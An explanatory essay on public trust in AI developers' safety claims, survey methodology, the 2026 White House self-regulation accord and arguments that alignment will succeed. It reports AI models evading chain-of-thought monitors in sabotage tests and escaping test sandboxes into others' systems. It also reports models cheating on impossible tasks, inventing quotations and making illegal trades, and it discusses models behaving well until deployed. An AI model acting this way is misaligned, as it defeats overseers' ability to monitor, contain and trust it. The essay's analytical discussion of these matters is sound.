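# Public trust in AI developers' safety claims, and the belief that the risks will be handled

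## What trust in a safety claim means, and how surveys measure it

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants. When one of them releases a new model, it usually makes safety claims, which are public statements that the model is safe enough, that the company tested it first, or that the company will take a stated precaution. Hardly anyone outside the company can fully verify these claims, so belief in them depends largely on trust in the developer. Pollsters now measure that trust, and the results bear on whether governments should leave safety to the developers.

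On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a short account of its safety, *Safety overview* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and ties precautions to them. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI justified the release by citing stronger protections. The company said that Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into doing what it should refuse) better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Automated monitors would also watch the model whenever it used tools for outside customers.

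An outside reader has to take nearly all of this on trust. The coding tasks are internal, so she cannot rerun them. She also does not know how often the flagging system misses something, so half as many flags could mean that the model misbehaves half as often or that it is better at avoiding detection. OpenAI gave some reason to worry about the second possibility when it reported that Astra has more control than Sol over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. A reader can credit the company for publishing them but still not know how far to rely on the monitoring.

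A safety claim also includes a judgment that no test can settle. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards for the GPT-5.6 models "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the long technical report that comes with a release), Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. How much risk and uncertainty to accept is partly a question of values. Someone could believe every number in both documents and still think the companies had accepted too much risk on other people's behalf.

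### Trust, trustworthiness and use

Trust is the willingness to rely on someone whose conduct one cannot fully check. It differs from mere reliance because trust can be betrayed. In an example from a University of Nottingham explainer, a man relies on his desk to hold up a computer, but the desk would not betray him by giving way, as a person he trusted could. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that beyond this distinction, philosophers disagree about what trust consists of and how it relates to reliance. A person or company is trustworthy if it is in fact competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Public trust often does not match trustworthiness. People may trust a careless developer more than a careful one, so a poll of the public cannot show which developer is careful.

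The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002) that we need trust because all guarantees are incomplete, and that we don't need it where we have proof. Since trust goes beyond the guarantees, she reasoned, some of it will be misplaced, so more trust is not a sensible goal in itself. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she gave the example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and handed him their savings. She argued that the aim should be trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused", which means finding out who is trustworthy, and about what. *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her research for the REF, the British assessment of university work, describes the evidence needed as some sense of the other party's competence, honesty and reliability "in the relevant matters".

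Applied to an AI developer, that gives separate things to doubt.

Competence is whether the company's tests measure what it thinks they measure. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised some of Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs, a mistake that gives no reason to suspect deceit (OpenAI, 2026). A harder problem arises when models detect that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic conceded this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

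Honesty means that the company reports what it found, including unwelcome results. O'Neill holds that deception damages trust far more than honest mistakes do. Publishing unwelcome results, as OpenAI did with Astra's monitoring problem, is some evidence of honesty, though outsiders see only the results a company chose to publish.

Motive concerns whether a company will still act well when doing so is expensive, and its reliability over time depends on that. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorized. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, when it released the successor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the launch came amid intense competition with Anthropic, which was days from its stock market debut,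 and a funding round that valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. The scrapped release is evidence that OpenAI will bear some cost for safety, but the money at stake is a reason to wonder how much. OpenAI itself decided both to scrap the first model and to release its successor.

O'Neill doubts that publishing more will settle such questions. People place trust well, she argues, when they can trace a particular claim to a particular source and run some check on it, and a flood of information they cannot check may leave them more suspicious than before. System cards are open to this complaint. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's decision that its November model had not reached the next danger level for biological weapons. But he wanted to know what test result *would* have put it there. Without that, even a practiced reader can only agree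 or disagree with the company's judgment. Independent testers help, within limits. In a lecture on auditing at Gresham College, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill argued that an audit should be linked to trust only because, done well, it can reveal untrustworthiness as well as trustworthiness. (How outsiders can check each kind of safety claim is a matter for the developers' record.)

Surveys seldom measure competence, honesty and motive separately. In Britain the polling company YouGov asked which groups people trusted to tell the truth, a question Kellner (2012) used in *The problem of trust*, a commentary on politicians and journalists. That question covers only honesty, and a respondent could think a developer truthful but not competent. O'Neill makes a related complaint about such polls in general. She might trust her doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack, and a pollster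 who asks whether she trusts doctors gets an average of the two.

Whether people use a chatbot may indicate whether they trust its answers, but it indicates very little about whether they trust the developer's claim to have stopped others from misusing it. O'Neill tends to treat what people do as better evidence of trust than what they tell pollsters. People who seriously distrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water, so if they say they distrust the water company but keep drinking from the tap, she gives more weight to the drinking. On this reasoning, widespread use of chatbots would show that people trust the developers. But O'Neill also says that behavior is poor evidence of trust or mistrust where people have no choice, and nobody can opt out of a public harm. The gravest risks in a system card are of this kind. Someone who deletes ChatGPT is protected from its bad advice, but not from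 a stranger who uses a model to break into the local hospital's computers.

The remaining evidence is what people say, which O'Neill also thinks unreliable, because people can say they mistrust something without consequence. Her doubt applies to polls about AI and is a reason to look closely at what each pollster asked. The polls are still useful, since public opinion is worth knowing even when people have no way to act on it as consumers.

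### Who or what would handle the risks

"The risks will be handled" can express at least three beliefs. A person may expect developers to handle the risks through testing and restraint, or government to handle them through law and enforcement. Or they may think the risks will turn out to be small, or solvable as they come up, whoever is in charge.

People can have different reasons for expecting AI's risks to be handled, and none of these reasons implies another. Someone who thinks developers will cut corners may be confident that Congress or the European Union will stop them. Another person may think legislators are too slow but expect companies to fix faulty products because they would otherwise lose customers. A third may trust neither legislators nor companies but not worry, because he expects the technology to stall well short of anything dangerous. All three would give the same answer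 to a poll that asked whether AI's risks "will be dealt with."

Better questionnaires split the question up. In its February 2026 survey of American adults, *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), Pew Research Center asked separately about confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively, and AI's impact on society over the next 20 years. These match the three beliefs only roughly. "U.S. companies" that "develop and use" AI include a bank with a chatbot as well as OpenAI, and "responsibly" covers both competence and motive. A respondent may doubt that government will regulate effectively because she expects it to do too little or too much. The impact question matches least well, because someone can expect serious accidents and still answer positively because of new medicines, or expect no accidents and answer negatively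 because of job losses.

Default optimism is the expectation that the risks of AI will be dealt with in the ordinary course, without special effort. Any of the three beliefs can support it, but holding one of them is not enough. For example, a campaigner who expects government to act because people like her will force it to is counting on special effort. Resignation is easy to mistake for default optimism because both can lead people to do nothing, but resigned people expect harm and think they cannot affect it.

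People take three main positions on how to handle the risks of AI. Supporters of self-regulation think developers can keep the risks acceptable through rules they write, apply and can change themselves, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Default optimists think things will be okay without anyone making a special effort. Supporters of safeguards before deployment think a system should have to pass tests, meet standards or win approval before release. These safeguards still require trust, because somebody has to run the tests and the public has to believe the results. O'Neill quotes the old question of who will guard the guardians, and thinks it has no complete answer.

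### What to check in a poll

The most basic fact about a poll is how it recruited its respondents. In a random sample, the pollster selects people in a way that gives every adult a known chance of being chosen. Pew recruits its panel this way, mainly by writing to randomly drawn home addresses. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered to take surveys, often for small rewards. Opt-in panels are far cheaper, and many polls on AI use them.

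Pollsters correct both kinds by weighting. If people without a college degree make up 60% of adults but only 40% of a sample, each of them counts as one and a half people, and each graduate counts as two thirds of a person. This corrects the imbalance in education, but not differences the pollster hasn't measured. That matters for surveys about AI, because people who sign up for online surveys may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and schooling. Pew interviews some of its panel by telephone, which brings in people who would not fill in a web form.

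The margin of error covers the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gave some answer, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 1,000 respondents and an answer of 50%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points either way. If the pollster drew many fresh samples, about 95 results in 100 would fall within 3 points of the true figure. The margin is about 6 points for a subgroup of 250 people. For a change between two separate polls of 1,000, it is about 4.4 points, so a 3-point rise from one year to the next may be only sampling error. Weighting widens the margin. The formula gives 1.4 points for the 5,119 adults in Pew's February survey, but Pew reported 1.6, the margin for a simple random sample of about 3,750.

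The margin of error does not account for people who refused to take part or could not be reached, respondents who misunderstood the question or clicked at random, or wording that pushed them toward an answer. On many topics, errors from these sources can be larger than 3 points. Pollsters often publish a margin of error for opt-in polls too, but it depends on the assumption that the weighted volunteers behave like a random sample.

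Wording deserves at least as much attention as sample size. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads them, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. They may agree that developers should have to prove their models safe, then agree a week later that developers should be free to release models without delay. Agree/disagree questions therefore tend to overstate support for the position in the statement. Pew avoided this problem in its confidence questions by having people answer on a scale from "a great deal" to "none". It also rotated the order of the answers, randomized whether companies or government came up first, and offered "not sure" as an answer. Whether a poll offers "not sure" matters when comparing it with others, because people with no opinion will usually pick another answer if that one is missing.

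A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between competing options, such as strict testing with slower progress or lighter testing with faster progress. It reveals priorities that an agree/disagree question hides, since almost anyone will agree to more safety when no tradeoff is mentioned. But the pollster chooses the tradeoff, and respondents may answer differently when the alternative to testing is "falling behind China" than when it is "higher profits for tech companies." A sponsor who wants a particular result can choose the wording that favors it.

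It helps to know who paid for a poll. Advocacy groups and companies both commission polls on AI, and a sponsor can influence what the public learns without altering the numbers, by choosing the questions and then publicizing only the answers it likes. The best protection is a complete questionnaire with the result for every item. Pew published exact wordings and results for its February survey and marked where it was holding back further questions.

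Even a flawless poll question about AI safety is a poor measure of salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when no pollster has raised it, for instance when they vote. The question itself brings the issue to mind. Someone can sincerely want AI systems tested before release and never choose a candidate for that reason. Researchers get closer to salience by asking people to name the country's most important problems without a list, or to weigh AI against prices, health care and crime.

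## The case for letting developers regulate themselves

Supporters of self-regulation can admit that AI companies make mistakes and care about money, because they claim only that developers' own rules will keep the risks lower, or burden society less, than a legislature's would. Self-regulation is also roughly federal policy in the United States. After six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026, Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would "stick to a self-regulatory framework".

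Developers differ on how far self-regulation should go. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg welcomed the accord as a reason for public confidence. OpenAI signed it too, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the company had urged Congress earlier that month to pass safety legislation.

### Why developers might do it better

A developer works with a model for months before most outsiders see it. Its staff know what went into the training, can test versions without the usual safeguards, and can later see how customers use and misuse the product. A government inspector would have to ask the company for most of this. Similar thinking seems to lie behind the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, limited membership to organizations that build and deploy frontier models (the most capable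 ones) and show a strong commitment to their safety.

Companies can also change their rules faster than a legislature can. A test written into law might be out of date before the law took effect, while a developer can replace a test as soon as it stops being informative. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea of a company safety framework in 2023. By the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve developers had published one, and Anthropic's had reached version 2.2. The Frontier Model Forum points out that these frameworks must prepare for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged, which lawmakers can hardly list in advance. According to ABP Live's *AI Gets New Name*, the industry also argues that strict government oversight could slow innovation and economic growth.

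Even without a special AI law, developers also have commercial and legal reasons to be careful. A bank won't keep paying for a model that leaks its clients' records. An insurer that has to cover the damage will charge a careless developer more or refuse coverage, and a court can make the developer pay those it harmed. Martin Whittaker, who runs the business research group Just Capital, says in its *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* that developers increasingly see public trust as "the key to success". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in a guide for business clients titled *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and federal regulators as increasingly aggressive in investigating alleged harms from AI.

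Finally, a developer can release a model gradually. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, including banks and large technology companies, and added another 150 organizations in June 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. If the early users find a fault, the company can fix it before millions of people depend on the product. Some faults appear only in real use, so on this view a long wait for approval would also delay finding them.

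### How a company safety framework works

A safety framework is a document describing how a developer will handle the most severe risks. The developer first names a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold, usually by describing what a model would have to be able to do for ordinary precautions to be inadequate. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, which GPT-6 Astra reached, is one such threshold.

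The company next tests the model to see whether it has crossed the threshold. It may give the model hacking problems, compare its answers on biology with those of experts, or pay people to attack it in search of weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. In the *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which the Biden White House brokered, developers promised to use both internal and external red teams. Test results alone seldom settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. For example, a model may solve some of the hacking problems with a lot of help, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as crossing it.

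If the model has crossed the threshold, the framework calls for precautions, such as filters that block dangerous requests, tighter security around the model, or access limited to approved customers. The company then judges whether these have reduced the risk enough. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers promised to define the point at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024) quotes their further promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that point.

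The company makes the decision at each of these steps. The Seoul commitments let organizations set their own risk thresholds, according to an article on Nordot. Under the text from the AI Seoul Summit (2024), companies should assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, but each company decides for itself who has the final say. Outsiders can advise or run some of the tests. METR noted that three of the policies expressed an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards, which falls short of giving an outsider a veto.

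Astra is a fair example of self-regulation. OpenAI defined the Critical level, concluded that its own model had reached it, chose the protections, and decided they were good enough for release. A supporter can reasonably say that the framework worked, because OpenAI gave its flagship product an alarming label and strengthened the protections. A critic can reply that OpenAI would still have been the one deciding if the protections had been inadequate.

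Publishing a framework makes it easier to catch a company breaking its commitments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) recommends that developers state before training what capabilities they expect, which thresholds apply, and which internal and external teams will run the tests. Outsiders could then compare these statements with what the company did, once after testing and again at release. This would show whether the developer had followed its own rules, but not whether the rules were strict enough.

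### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to four things:

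- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems are fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
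- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The agreement states no penalty for a company that ignores it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the agreement also establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The agreement's clause on hacking followed incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed in 2026.

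In a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" that the technology will work as intended. An outside audit would be better than a company's unsupported word. But under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. None of the four commitments requires anyone to publish the findings, so the public would mostly learn just that an audit had taken place.

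The accord is also vaguer than its predecessor about future regulation. In 2023 the companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The 2026 text says only that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The administration followed up on October 4, when Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and commissioned the president's council of science advisers to study the risks.

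On December 3 the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and they agreed on deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance by the same date. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" but still called the accord nonbinding. The deadlines should expose a company that does nothing, but they would do much less to show whether a company had hired an undemanding auditor.

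### How well the argument holds up

Developers do know about the risks, but that doesn't mean they should judge which ones are acceptable. A company can understand a danger and still have a financial reason to accept it, because it collects the profit while other people bear much of the harm.

Lawsuits and insurance correct this only in part. Suppose a release would earn a developer $2 billion but carries a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the release is a bad bet for society. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying out $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and it can still expect to gain $1.5 billion from the release. Insurance leaves the same gap because a policy pays only up to its limit. Customers are also more likely to punish a developer when its product fails them than when it helps a stranger attack someone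 else.

Supporters can answer that people who run companies care about more than expected profit, and that the prospect of bankruptcy makes them more careful. That is plausible for ordinary product failures, where the harm is visible and the victims can sue. It is much less reassuring for the rare disasters that the frameworks exist to prevent.

Public concern, and the risk it poses to a company's reputation, doesn't seem to be enough by itself to get large companies to explain their AI precautions. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reviewed public information about 1,002 of the largest US companies on nine AI issues, including board oversight and data protection. Nearly half disclosed nothing on any of the issues, and 10% had a policy that explicitly addressed preventing harm, deception or manipulation. Technology companies did better, averaging about two issues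 out of nine. Most of the 1,002 companies use AI rather than build general-purpose models, so these results are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic in particular.

One reply to the complaint that developers judge their own case is that the government isn't a neutral judge either. In June 2026 federal officials ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch, citing national security. Anthropic disputed that the technique the government had flagged was dangerous and said that rival models could do the same. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, said of the dispute that there was "no neutral way to settle it", and noted Anthropic's objection that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. Moving the decision to Washington may therefore replace one interested party with another. But this is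 at least as good an argument for an independent body that has to publish its reasons as for leaving the decision with the developer. The episode also shows that self-regulation in the United States has limits, since the government was prepared to intervene against a particular model.

Speed is a good reason not to write test scores into a statute, but a weaker reason to have no statute, because a law can require a company to keep a framework, follow it and submit to audits while leaving the technical details open to revision. Crowell & Moring describe state laws that already require transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, argue for a federal law that would be neither industry self-regulation nor strict approval before release. The flexibility that lets a company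 tighten its rules overnight also lets it loosen them just as quickly, and it will be most tempted to do so when a rival is ahead.

I think competition is the hardest problem for this position. A developer that delays a model for safety loses customers to any competitor that doesn't, so even a company that wanted to be careful might conclude that its restraint would achieve nothing. The companies could address this by agreeing on common standards, and under the accord they meet regularly to do so. But Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A law would bind every developer in the country without requiring competitors to make a deal. Supporters of self-regulation reply, correctly, that an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, but the accord doesn't bind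 them either.

Gradual release works best for faults that appear early, do limited damage and can be reversed. It is unreliable for faults that stay hidden until a model is widely used, and it does nothing about harm that occurs before release. Some of the 2026 incidents involved harm before release. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission. Gradual release is also compatible with binding rules, since a regulator could require it.

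### Who in the public holds this view

Just Capital's study included an online survey of 1,000 American adults on August 18, 2026, which asked who should oversee AI's development and safety. The most popular answer, at 23%, was a federal agency like the FDA, which approves medicines. An industry coalition of AI technology leaders was chosen by 18%, an international board of industry experts by 13%, and an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress by 11%. Another 20% answered "not sure", and the remaining option was a bipartisan congressional committee.

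The 18% who chose the industry coalition come closest to supporting self-regulation, though a coalition that monitors its members is stricter than a company that monitors itself. Among people who use AI every day, 29% chose the coalition and another 18% chose the association overseen by Congress, so nearly half wanted industry leaders to do the monitoring, with or without congressional oversight.

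Daily users still seemed concerned about the risks. In the same survey, 78% of them supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each release could be evaluated more carefully, compared with 72% of all adults. They were also more likely to say that increased competition from Chinese models would be a major problem if development paused or slowed (46%, compared with 33% overall). One possible reading is that daily users want more caution and think the industry has the expertise to provide it. Another is that they are more likely to have an opinion, since people who used AI less were more likely to answer "not sure" about a pause. The survey data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The respondents were also not a random sample, and Just Capital sells companies data on how their disclosures compare with public expectations.

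A pause would also increase trust in developers only modestly. About half of adults (51%) said it would increase their trust in AI companies, but just 18% said it would do so a lot.

In other American polls, similarly small groups favor leaving the decision to companies. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, 16% said companies should generally have the final say when they disagree with the government about safety, while 49% chose the government and 35% were unsure. Gallup also found that 16% would let each company create its own rules.

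Support looks much larger when people don't have to choose between industry and government. In a Fox News poll of registered voters that Balara (2026) reported in May, 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI and 51% said the same of the federal government, so at least some must have wanted both. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, women and younger voters preferred to have the industry monitor its own creations, while men and voters over 65 preferred Congress.

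## The view that it will be okay

Someone can expect AI to turn out well without much faith in company rules. The people who argue in detail that it will turn out well are mostly researchers, and several of them work for AI developers. Few are strictly default optimists, because they expect many people to work hard on the risks.

### Barak's prediction and his advice

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote *You will be OK* around New Year 2026 for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where many people think AI could kill everyone. A member had posted about turning 20 in what might be the last years before an apocalypse, and the replies made Barak worry about the forum's younger readers.

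Barak expects AI to improve steadily but unevenly. He wouldn't be surprised if we cured cancer before San Francisco reduced the bureaucracy around building. He thinks this unevenness means the world will need people's work for at least several more decades. He thinks the most likely outcome is that life improves greatly for the vast majority of people, about as much as it has since preindustrial times. He calls this one of many possible outcomes and says he is deeply unsure of his predictions. He also notes that researchers have not solved alignment, and that things could go badly even if they do.

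He also argues that if there is some chance of doom you can't influence, you should concentrate on the futures in which it doesn't happen. Americans and Russians went about their lives during the Cold War even though a nuclear war could have killed them. Where you have some control, he says, you should take the sensible precaution, such as wearing a seat belt, and then stop thinking about the risk.

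So many readers objected to the title that Barak published an addendum on January 1, 2026. He did not mean that every reader would be okay or that AI could not be catastrophic. Nor did he mean to excuse governments or companies, "including my own," from responsibility, so his post does not justify a developer testing too little.

Several commenters thought the post still confused a claim of fact with a plan of action. One wrote that most of the post argues for a plan, which can be useful whether or not "you will be OK" is true. Another pointed out that people avoid smoking even though most smokers don't die of lung cancer, so an outcome doesn't have to be likely to deserve attention. Barak answered that he had said much the same about seat belts. His rule covers only risks that a person can't affect.

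Other readers thought Barak was reassuring them about the wrong danger. A young commenter said that Barak, with his savings and well-paid job at a leading AI company, was like someone on a hill telling a seaside village that it will be fine as a tsunami approaches. Barak agreed that he was comfortable, but said that no one has a hill to stand on if the risk is human extinction. His reply is fair about extinction but weak about jobs, because an established professor is safer from losing work than a student is. Another reader said that the uncertainty itself was the problem, because nobody knows what career to prepare for. In their long exchange, Barak conceded that he had addressed only part of what worries people.

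### Why one belief can support both calm and effort

An example with invented numbers shows why Barak can give individuals and companies different advice. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. A nurse can't change that chance, so if she worries about it for an hour every evening, she only loses the hour. A developer or a regulator can take precautions that lower the chance to 9%, which reduces the expected damage by $100 billion. If the precautions cost $20 billion, the expected benefit is five times the cost. The nurse and the regulator agree about the size of the risk, but it makes sense for her to put it out of her mind and for the regulator to work on it full time.

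The overall level of risk doesn't affect either decision. If the chance were 3% and the same precautions lowered it to 2%, they would still be worth $100 billion, and worrying would still do the nurse no good. So an official can't dismiss the precautions just because he thinks catastrophe is unlikely. He would have to argue that they wouldn't lower the risk by much, or that they cost too much.

A purely selfish developer might still refuse to pay for the precautions, because bankruptcy would cap its losses far below society's. The example therefore supports effort by a regulator more strongly than voluntary effort by a company.

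The nurse has some power, since she can vote and campaign. One of Barak's commenters wrote that in a democracy everyone shares control of the decisions that matter here, and called the post a "call to quietism". If ten million people campaigning together had a 10% chance of getting the precautions adopted, the campaign would be worth $8 billion on average after subtracting the cost of the precautions, or $800 per campaigner. That would be enough to justify each of them spending an evening on it, but not losing a night's sleep over it.

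Barak denied that he was encouraging passivity. He told another reader that people should campaign for AI regulation or a pause if they believe in it, and that his advice was only about how to think in everyday life. The distinction is sound, but people may not keep to it, because someone who has stopped thinking about a problem is unlikely to join a campaign about it. One commenter argued that this happened with nuclear weapons, and that the United States badly underinvested in preparing to recover from a nuclear war partly because people assumed that it either wouldn't happen or would kill everyone. Barak replied that policymakers shouldn't have thought that way, and that perhaps the country should have built the fallout shelters whose funding it cut in the 1970s. He still thought it wise for ordinary people not to live in fear.

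### Expecting governments to respond

Many older stories of AI catastrophe assume that almost nobody notices the danger in time. A small team builds a system in private, the system improves itself within weeks or even hours, and governments have no chance to react. By late 2023 there was a good argument that this assumption was wrong. AI had improved over several years in products that millions of people used. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, Congress had held hearings, and prominent scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. This all happened while AI had done little economic damage. If governments react this much to fairly harmless systems, they will probably react more strongly to dangerous ones.

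Governments may still react badly. In 1998 the US Congress passed a copyright law that made it illegal to break digital locks even when no copyright infringement followed, and critics say it discouraged useful security research. So someone who expects regulation anyway has a reason to spend less effort demanding it and more getting the details right.

Events since 2023 give more support to the claim that governments would notice the risks than to the claim that they would respond well. Federal officials ordered Anthropic to cut off a model in June 2026, and some states have passed AI laws. But the main federal agreement with developers is still the voluntary accord, which carries no penalty.

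Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about the technical work but expects governance to lag behind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.) In an interview Robert Wiblin published in June 2026, Shah said that alignment research closely resembles research that makes models more capable, so an AI that speeds up one should speed up the other. Governance takes different skills, and he doubts that the people who work on it will want to use AI in the same way. He named speeding up governance as one of the two things he would work on if he had to change careers.

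### Expecting engineers to solve alignment

Shah has argued for the technical work for years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, he gave an "extremely rough" 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without additional intervention from longtermists. Longtermists give great weight to the far future, and at the time they did much of the work on extinction risk from AI. The estimate leaves out other dangers, such as criminal misuse of AI.

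His main reason for optimism was that he expected AI to develop gradually. If it does, systems should fail in small ways before they fail disastrously, and researchers can learn from the small failures. He expected them to fix the underlying cause of a problem instead of patching the symptom and releasing the system again. He gave the example of AI systems treating some groups unfairly, which prompted a lot of research once people noticed it. In his newsletter, *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, he summed up his optimism by saying that "nobody wants to build unaligned AI".

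In December 2025, Shah told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs a podcast on AI risk, that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but that no argument showed it was likely. He still held this view after looking at many examples of models lying and cheating. Developers train models by rewarding them for success on tasks that last perhaps a week, or at most a month. A model trained this way might learn to cheat for a high score by the end of the week, but it would need a much longer-term goal to have a reason to seize power. Shah sees no strong argument that training on short tasks will produce such a goal.

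Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, went further in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025). He argued that as developers train models harder, the models mostly get better at doing what the developers intend. In one test, a model acting as a stock trader made an illegal trade on inside information while its managers pressed it for results. Garriga-Alonso read this as a subordinate guessing what its bosses wanted. When the model's instructions strongly discouraged such trades, it almost never made them. He also cited an experiment in which training a model against a lie detector that reads its internal activity cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. He concluded that researchers should keep watching for trouble, but that "the tools we have now will probably suffice".

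Many readers of Garriga-Alonso's post had not found models to be as honest as he described. One had asked a chatbot for quotations from a PDF and received invented ones, even after he insisted on real quotes. Another cited Anthropic's own finding that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of a set of impossible programming tasks, even when instructed to report that a task was impossible. Garriga-Alonso thought the invented quotations looked more like fumbling than deliberate deception. The distinction matters for the forecast because one would expect a more capable model to fumble less but deceive more skillfully. He conceded that such errors might be hard to remove and that the example had changed his mind a bit.

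A few days later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which was adapted from an internal document and not written as a reply. He agreed that current models are mostly well aligned but disagreed about how much that proves, because he thinks developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, but they will lose that check when a model's work becomes too complex for anyone to follow.

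Of the dangers he has listed, Hubinger is most worried about training models to pursue goals over long periods, for example by running a company. Gathering money and influence helps a model succeed at such a task, and a model with long-term goals of its own would have a reason to behave well until it was in use. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20 to 25%. He once saw a 5 to 10% chance that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself produce a dangerous system, and he now puts it at 1 to 5%.

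Shah largely agrees with Hubinger about the evidence from current models. He told 80,000 Hours that today's models don't yet have the abilities that made him worry, so success in aligning them is little evidence about future ones. Some alignment researchers are also cautious. *Alignment is not solved*, a blog post, reports that a team spent a good part of 2025 on supervising models at hard tasks with no clear right answer, made little progress, and doesn't really know why.

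### Can developers learn from their mistakes?

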